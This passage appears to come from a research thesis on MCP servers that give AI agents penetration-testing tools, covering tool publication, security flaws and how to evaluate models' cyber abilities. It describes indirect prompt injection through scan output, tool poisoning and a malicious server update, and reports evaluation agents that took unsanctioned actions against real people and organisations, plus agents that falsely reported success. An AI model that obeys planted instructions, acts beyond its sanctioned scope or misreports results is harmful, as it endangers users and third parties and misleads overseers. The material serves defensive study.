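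Much of the disagreement is about who would lack these tools if the code were not public. A skilled group can build its own framework, as GTG-1002 did. A small company probably cannot, but it benefits from a public tool only if it has somebody to fix the flaws the tool finds, whereas an unskilled intruder can benefit without that step. Nobody appears to have measured how much each group gains from open publication, so neither side can show whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

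Removing a project from a code host is a weaker form of restriction. It stops new users from finding the project in the usual place and ends official updates. Old copies may gradually stop working as the programs they call change. The owner can also move users to a closed edition and choose its customers, as ThreatBook did with CyberStrikeAI.

But withdrawing a project does not remove the copies people have already made. HexStrike AI had more than 1,000 forks by November 2025, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35028* (2025), an advisory about a flaw in the project's code. Those forks would survive if the original disappeared, and some might still contain the flaw. A programmer with a coding agent could also write a similar server from the public documentation. Withdrawing a popular project may therefore inconvenience casual users and make the remaining copies less safe for honest ones, while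 determined attackers keep their copies. Withdrawal probably achieves more in the first few days, before many people have copied the code.

### Instructions in what the target sends back

When a model reads a web page or a scan result, the text enters the same context as the user's instructions. The model may then follow instructions that an attacker planted in that text, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Security testers are unusually exposed to this because the owner of a malicious website or a malware author controls much of what the model reads, and the model may be connected to Metasploit.

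Zhang and colleagues sampled 177 tools from 20 popular general-purpose servers and confirmed that 95 of them (54%) could carry such instructions. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model in a form that still worked as an instruction, but they did not measure how often models obeyed. The true share may be higher, because they could not safely test some of the other 82 tools. They also report that 132 tools, apparently out of the 143 that their automated system had flagged, passed on outside text without filtering it.

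None of the 20 servers is dedicated to hacking, but the sample includes browser servers of the kind that web testers use. The study's criteria also apply to other security tools. The danger is greatest when outsiders can write the source text, that text arrives unchanged, the result can contain whole sentences, and nothing filters it.

Nmap reports how a service describes itself, and the target's owner can choose that text and include an instruction for the model. Burp's history is riskier because it returns up to 5,000 characters of a page, which is plenty for an instruction. The strings tool in a disassembler returns whatever the program's author wrote. A list of port numbers marked "open" or "closed" has no room for an instruction, so a parser that keeps only a few facts like these may make a server safer as well as saving context.

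Approvals and target lists limit what an injected instruction can do, for example by preventing a scan of another company. They don't help if the instruction causes the model to skip a page or report that a machine is secure. Neither requires a forbidden call, and the tester may never notice.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

A malicious server can put instructions in a tool's description. This attack, called tool poisoning, can work even if the model never calls the tool, because the host loads the description in advance.

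*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients against four poisoned tools in November 2025. The table shows how many clients stopped each attack.

| What the hidden instruction asked for | Stopped | Partly stopped | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Record the user's activity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
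| Show a misleading link | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The clients fully stopped the attack in 16 of 28 cases. Cursor accounted for four of the five complete failures and Cline for the other. Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions for suspicious content before giving them to the model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Some of their results support this. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only Claude Desktop fully stopped the attempt to read private files. However, Cursor, which did worst, ran with its default selection of models, so those models may be partly responsible for its failures. In several of the successful defences, the refusal also came from the model. The paper gives only one result for each combination of client and attack, which is too little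 to rank the clients reliably.

The study also found that stolen text could go unseen during approval in Claude Desktop and Cline, because the user had to scroll sideways to see a call's long arguments in full. People who approve many calls also tend to stop reading them, and a penetration test can involve a hundred. Users might read more carefully if asked to approve once per target or per stage, but they would then see less of what the model does.

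Huang and colleagues also cite MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 live servers. The most vulnerable of 20 agents, which used o1-mini, followed the hidden instructions in 72.8% of cases. The agent that refused most often used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Both models are old, so newer ones may do better. Huang and colleagues cite another study, of 1,899 open-source servers, that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, so poisoned tools seem to be fairly uncommon.

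A server can also turn malicious after the user has approved it. Patel and colleagues describe postmark-mcp, an email server that was a clean copy of an official one up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to someone else. Staying on one reviewed version prevents this but delays security fixes. Users of Kali servers have another reason to be careful, because so many of those projects have nearly the same name.

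### Flaws in the servers' own code

A server that isn't malicious can still be dangerous if its programmer made a mistake. Many security servers insert the model's arguments into a command string and pass it to a shell. If the server doesn't check the arguments, it is vulnerable to command injection, in which an argument ends the intended command and starts another.

HexStrike AI had such a flaw. It did not check these arguments by default, and the injected command ran with the server's own privileges, typically those of the administrator, according to *CVE-2025-35028 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). AHA!, the group that found the flaw, estimated its severity at 9.1 out of 10, assuming the server ran with its default settings and required no login.

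AHA! reported the flaw to the developer on 1 October 2025 and published it on 30 November. Its timeline lists no reply. Kali added HexStrike AI to its repositories twelve days after publication. As of 19 January, the project's code had last changed on 6 November.

This flaw matters even in a program whose purpose is to run commands. If the server requires no login, anyone who can reach it over the network can take over the tester's machine, which may hold passwords and reports from several clients. The flaw also undermines approval, because a user who agrees to an Nmap scan may be agreeing to a second command hidden in its arguments. An attacker might not need to reach the server, because text on a target's website could cause the model to write the harmful argument. Limiting the server to local connections would not prevent that.

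The server for the disassembler radare2 filtered dangerous commands, but attackers could get around the filter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6942* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. It affected versions up to 1.6.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-6942* lists a fix in version 1.7.0. A small Nmap server also had a command injection flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3484* (2026) rates as medium severity, and a patch is available.

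These filters are fragile because the programmer has to think of every character that a shell treats specially. Avoiding the shell and passing the program its arguments as separate items is safer, because none of them can then start a new command. The server should still check the arguments, because a security program may have dangerous options. Running the server in a container under an account with few privileges limits the damage from any remaining mistakes.

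### PentestChain's four adversaries

Patel and colleagues considered several of these dangers when they designed PentestChain. They describe four positions an adversary could occupy, match each with controls, and assign their own risk ratings.

| Adversary | What could happen | Controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious client | It directs the server at a machine the operator may not test | Local connections only, list of permitted targets | Low |
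| A hostile server or a poisoned description | It gives the model hidden instructions | No tools for writing files or running repairs, log of every call | Medium |
| A server that exploits a flaw in the client | It runs code on the operator's machine | Log, use of a fixed client version | High |
| Someone who intercepts calls or misuses the server's permissions | The server repeats a call or acts for the wrong person | Local connections only, log | Low |

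The third row has a precedent. A flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers, let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine and was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. PentestChain can do little about such a flaw because it is in the client.

The paper does not test any of the controls, and some of the ratings look optimistic. It says that every scan tool checks the list of targets, but not whether the exploit tool does. Removing the tools that write files leaves the exploit tool in place, so a poisoned description could still contain an instruction to use it. A log helps only after an attack, and PentestChain's log would not record an attack by a different server on the client.

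The four positions also leave out the target. When a service matches nothing on PentestChain's list of exploits, the system gives the model the service's description of itself and asks it to suggest a Metasploit module. The target's owner can write that description. PentestChain then checks that the module exists, which limits the harm, but by then the model has already read the text.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged which of 49 kinds of attack each of 13 add-on defences was in a position to stop, but did not measure how often the defences succeeded. Eleven of the 13 address tool poisoning, while only one addresses the interception of messages between client and server.

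## Which model abilities matter once tools are supplied, and how to test them

A good MCP server reduces a model's need to remember command syntax or exploit code. The model still has to choose tools, fill in their arguments, keep track of what it has found, plan the next steps, recover from errors and check whether an attack worked. If every model has the same tools, these abilities should account for more of the differences in performance between models.

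The rival view is that a strong model needs only a shell, because it already knows the tools' syntax and can write any program it lacks. Planning matters on both views, but they differ on how much MCP servers add, at least for the best models.

### Failures that better tools can repair

Before building PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five older penetration-testing systems, to learn why the agents failed. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then resolved their disagreements. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out, for example because it lacked a program, and a complexity barrier if the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but lost its way in the attack.

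| Failure | Share of failed runs | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% | Capability gap |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Capability gap |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% | Complexity barrier |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% | Complexity barrier |
| Too much or too little exploration | 12% | Complexity barrier |
| Failing to connect the stages of an attack | 12% | Complexity barrier |

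Of the failures, 58% were complexity barriers and 42% were capability gaps. The share that were complexity barriers was 32% on the short XBOW web challenges and 79% on GOAD, the practice Windows network with longer attacks. This fits the idea that planning and memory matter more as attacks get longer.

The paper also says that better tools resolve those 68% of XBOW failures, but its experiments don't support that. The tool layer raised XBOW scores from 54% to 68%, which removed 14 of the 46 percentage points of failure, or about 30%. The difference may be partly because the classified runs came from other agents and models. Another likely reason is that a failed run shows only the obstacle that stopped it. An agent that gets past a syntax error may then choose the wrong target.

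The claim that complexity barriers persist "regardless of tooling" holds for tools that run commands, but PentestGPT v2 improved when it got a planner and a memory, which are also software. With the planner's difficulty estimates, complexity barriers fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. Both rates are presumably percentages of the original number of failures, since they no longer add up to 100%. A server that stores results, like puffert's Kali server, could similarly reduce forgetting.

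Deng and colleagues think the complexity barriers all arise because agents can't tell how hard a line of attack will be. In a pilot study of 50 runs, GPT-4o's estimates of the number of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average. It was better at judging which of several attacks would take longer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The planner therefore uses only the ordering. On the practice machines, the original PentestGPT went 12.4 steps down a path before changing course, compared with 5.1 for the new version.

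Giving up sooner can make an agent abandon a workable attack. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 never took over ran a game protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly decided to probe the protocol, but gave up after three failures. Its planner could not distinguish a hopeless path from one that needed a new idea. In a live competition in 2025, where no solutions were public, the agent took over all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the highest category.

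Two challenges in Peng and colleagues' comparison show the same division. One required exploiting a known CVE. In about 57% of the runs, the agent identified the CVE but could not construct a working payload. Metasploit could supply the exploit if its library has one for that CVE. The other challenge required combining several flaws, and only 17% of the runs succeeded. In the rest, the agent did not find all the flaws or could not combine them, and no exploit library contains the right combination for one particular website. Each percentage comes from a single challenge, so other CVEs and combinations may be easier or harder.

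### A five-step attack

A simple calculation shows how the value of a server depends on the model. Suppose an attack takes five steps. At each step the model has to decide on the right action, which it does with probability 0.90, and then issue a correct command for it, which it does with probability 0.80. These numbers are invented for the illustration. If every decision and every command is independent, each step succeeds with probability

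0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

and the whole attack with probability 0.72⁵, or 19%.

| Command success | Planning success | One step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.784 | 30% |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.882 | 53% |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.960 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.970 | 86% |

A server that raises command success to 0.98 increases the attack's chance of success from 19% to 53%. Raising planning success to 0.98 as well increases it to 82%. Better planning adds about 28 percentage points for a model with the server but only 10 for a model without it, because a good plan is of little use if the commands keep failing. In both cases, better planning multiplies the chance of success by about 1.5.

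The last two rows describe a strong model that already has 0.98 for both. A server that raises its command success to 0.99 adds only about 4 points to its overall success. This small gain fits the rival view, but the gain depends on the length of the attack. Over 32 steps, the same improvement raises overall success from 27% to 38%, so a server can help even a model that rarely gets a command wrong if it has to issue enough commands.

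### What independence hides

The calculation assumes that one failed command ends the attack, but in practice a wrong command often returns an error and the model can try again. If the first model in the table always notices a failed command and gets one more try, its command success rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and the five-step attack succeeds 48% of the time, which is most of what the server achieved. A server that prevents errors therefore helps less when the model recovers well from them.

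Retrying works only if the second try has a fresh chance of success. A model that misunderstands the target will probably make the same mistake again, like the agent that tried to crack a password 47 times. Planning errors are also harder to notice than command errors. For example, a scan of the wrong machine still returns a normal result.

The calculation also leaves out cases where a model wrongly reports success. Of the 13 open-source agents that Peng and colleagues tested, eight reported a false flag in at least one challenge. Some mistook an encoded string for the flag, and some stopped early as a result. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. A false flag loses points in a CTF, but GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's invented findings themselves. Servers can help by returning evidence, such as a list of open sessions, but the model has to use it.

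A server can also worsen a model's planning while improving its commands. In a controlled study by Deng and colleagues, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when its context was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. If the server's tool definitions and long outputs reduced the first model's planning success from 0.90 to 0.85, the attack would succeed 40% of the time instead of 53%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If four steps each succeed with probability 0.96 and a fifth with probability 0.20, the attack works 17% of the time. A server that made the four easy steps certain to succeed would raise that only to 20%. The undocumented game protocol was a hard step like the fifth. A network often has several routes to the same data, though, so one failed step need not end the attack.

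The division into planning and commands is a simplification, because Incalmo's five actions each cover a whole stage of an attack and so handle some of the planning as well as the commands. A server with such actions would change both numbers in the table.

### The case for a plain shell

Some of the best evidence for the rival view comes from general coding agents. Peng and colleagues gave Kimi CLI and Claude Code a minimal prompt and no special penetration-testing framework. The two agents scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the 13 purpose-built agents. Some of the purpose-built agents evidently made their model perform worse. Of six agents with a searchable knowledge base, three improved when the researchers removed it, including one that rose from 42 to 57 and another that rose from 83 to 90. In the logs, retrieved material often did not fit the target and led the agent to pursue the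 wrong attack.

A model can also write a tool that doesn't exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering puzzle with a program written for an invented processor, according to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*. The model worked out the processor's instructions, wrote a disassembler for them and recovered the password in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert with professional tools took about 12 hours. A server for Ghidra or IDA would have helped little, because neither program could have supported the invented instructions. To exploit the Struts flaw, o3 needed only a tool for sending web requests, although a Metasploit server was available.

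These examples are fairly short tasks, where, by the calculation, a strong model also has the least to gain. The best purpose-built agent still scored 88, well above the two coding agents, so a good framework can help even on single challenges. Models with a shell almost always failed on Incalmo's simulated networks, but a rerun with a 2026 model would test the rival view more fairly.

Writing its own tools also takes a model tokens and time, and a tool written during an attack may have bugs. A strong model might therefore use a server to save effort even if it could manage without one. An attacker with a weaker or cheaper model might succeed only with the server. The rival view is most convincing for the strongest models, and it does not show that public servers are unimportant for misuse.

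Even a model that writes all its own tools has to keep track of its findings, recover from failures and choose its next step. If the rival view is right, the abilities named in the thesis matter just as much, but the servers contribute less.

### The UK institute's network ranges

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks) with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

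In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. If the 32 steps in The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step to complete the range 30% of the time, and about 98% to complete it 60% of the time. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack.

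*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models Kali Linux tools and additional cybersecurity tools, using a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The paper does not name the individual programs or explain how the model called them. The results therefore show what models can do when well supplied with tools, but not how much the tools contributed or whether MCP servers would have helped.

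In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular report that many older models soon stopped making progress, however many tokens they could use. Those models had trouble keeping track of their situation, recovering from failures and planning far ahead, which suggests that these abilities separate the models. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The agents used the same type of scaffold, so the improvement probably came from the models, although AISI could not separate their contribution from the scaffold's.

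*RangeFactory* (2026) is a more direct test with fixed tools. It gives every model the same prompt and attack tools and asks it to break into three machines in order, within one hour and 300 turns. All four models improved substantially when they were also given the target's services and the CVEs, which suggests that finding the flaws had been a serious obstacle. Even then, the best model succeeded on just over half of the networks, more than twice GPT-5.6-Luna's rate of 23.5% with the same tools and information. Each model had only one attempt per condition, and part of the gap may reflect willingness because refusals counted as failures.

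*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found similar weaknesses on other networks. Its agents missed hidden parts of the target, struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in, and gave very different results from run to run.

This evidence doesn't show how the models would perform against a well-defended company. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. On a defended network, a wrong command may have worse consequences than a wasted turn, which would make accurate commands and careful planning more valuable.

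### Four to seven months

Open-weight models can use the same servers on private hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from short tasks that test individual skills. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likened GLM-5.2's overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, but it covers much more than hacking.

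The larger gap on the ranges might mean that open-weight models are further behind in planning than in individual skills. If so, a server that supplies more skills would not close that gap. But AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long attack.

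An evaluator could test this by giving the model a tool that completes only the step where it stalled. If the model then continues to step 20, it probably lacked a skill that a server could supply. If it soon stalls again, better tools for individual steps are unlikely to be enough.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. The right server might reduce the gap a little further, and it can be tried with existing models. A full run on the range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if some runs get past the step where the others stall. DeepSeek did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

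### Tools in official evaluations

Official evaluations generally let the model type commands instead of connecting it to a particular set of MCP servers. In the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, listed in AISI's public collection of tests, the agent typically works through a shell on tasks that include a port scan with Nmap and an attack that uses a debugger.

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges with open internet access. This access allowed agents to download tools they needed, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that one prompt listed the tools already available and told the model to use a virtual environment (a separate folder for added software) for any extra packages. In principle, such an agent could have installed a public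 MCP server or anything else it found.

AISI stopped the tests after some agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. This makes the tests safer, but the results depend more on the evaluator's choice of tools, because an agent on a closed network can't download a missing program as an attacker's agent can.

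Test conditions can also compensate for a model's weakness at checking its own results. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent learned whether it had completed the task. An intruder gets no such feedback, so a model with this weakness may do better in the test than in a real attack.

Results are harder to compare because there is no standard set-up. AISI has published Inspect Cyber, an open-source framework, partly because teams that write their own set-up code have trouble reproducing each other's results. A common framework lets another team repeat a test with the same tools, but testers still have to work out which tools are the right ones.

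### A million combinations

Suppose an evaluator has 20 optional MCP servers and can connect or leave out each one. The number of possible combinations is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

At $85 per run, trying each combination once on The Last Ones would cost about $89 million. Ten runs of each would cost nearly $900 million. The actual cost would be even higher, because different server versions and settings add more combinations.

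Most of these combinations are not worth testing, because several servers do nearly the same job and a disassembler adds little to an attack on a website. The evaluator could sort the 20 servers into five groups, such as command execution, exploitation, web testing, reverse engineering and stored results. Using only the best server from each group leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and ten runs of each would cost $27,200. This assumes that the evaluator can identify the best server in each group, which may depend on the model.

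Ablation takes fewer runs. The evaluator starts with all the servers and removes one at a time, which needs 21 sets of runs for 20 servers. The results can mislead when servers overlap. If two servers can both run Nmap, removing either one changes nothing, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that port scanning does not matter. Adding one server at a time can instead miss servers that help mainly in combination, as a browser server and a Burp server may. Removing overlapping servers as a group avoids the first error, and testing pairs that are likely to work together reduces the second.

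Tool-use ablations have a precedent in biology testing, where the US AI Safety Institute's evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model includes a section on them (US AISI, 2024).

Small samples are a further problem. Mythos Preview's completions of The Last Ones rose from three in ten to six in ten between versions. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. An evaluator who compares 32 combinations with ten runs each will probably find some large differences due only to chance. It would make sense to run the best few combinations more times before drawing conclusions.

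### Rules for budgets and retesting

The most developed proposals for better testing concern how much computing power an agent can use. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of token budgets, stating the test conditions, and comparing models at the same budgets. In their own experiments, they ran each task five times per condition. They used a single scaffold and acknowledge that a different one could substantially change the results.

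In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task that the best recent models could reliably complete from about two hours of human work to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 identified the right attack on the last machine but did not have enough tokens left to carry it out.

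AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. AISI and Irregular suggest measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises when most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong.

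Both ideas would also apply to MCP servers. An evaluator could keep adding servers until new ones no longer help the model solve harder tasks, and could use the cost per success to see whether a server saves money even when it doesn't raise the success rate. But varying servers takes more runs than varying budgets, because one long run also shows how far the agent had got at each smaller budget, while every combination of servers needs its own runs.

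Deng and colleagues propose measuring capability gaps and complexity barriers separately. For MCP servers, short tasks would test whether the model can operate each tool, and long tasks would test whether it can combine them. A single overall score could hide that a model operates every tool well but fails to recall a password it found ten steps earlier.

A good result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. An evaluation of the official Metasploit server in June 2026 would not have covered running exploits, which Rapid7 added in July. Many public servers change without notice, so an evaluation described only as using "Kali tools" may be impossible to repeat a few months later. The report should list the servers, their versions and the tools the model called.

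Retesting after every release would be impractical. A new server that runs the same programs under different names probably changes little. There is more reason to repeat the test when a server takes over a whole stage of an attack or stores findings that the model previously failed to retain. A new version of the model is also a good reason, because it may be stronger or may do worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

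Retesting matters most for open-weight models. A company that finds a new danger in a closed model can restrict access to it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model is first evaluated with the servers available at the time, and people can connect it to better servers for years afterward.
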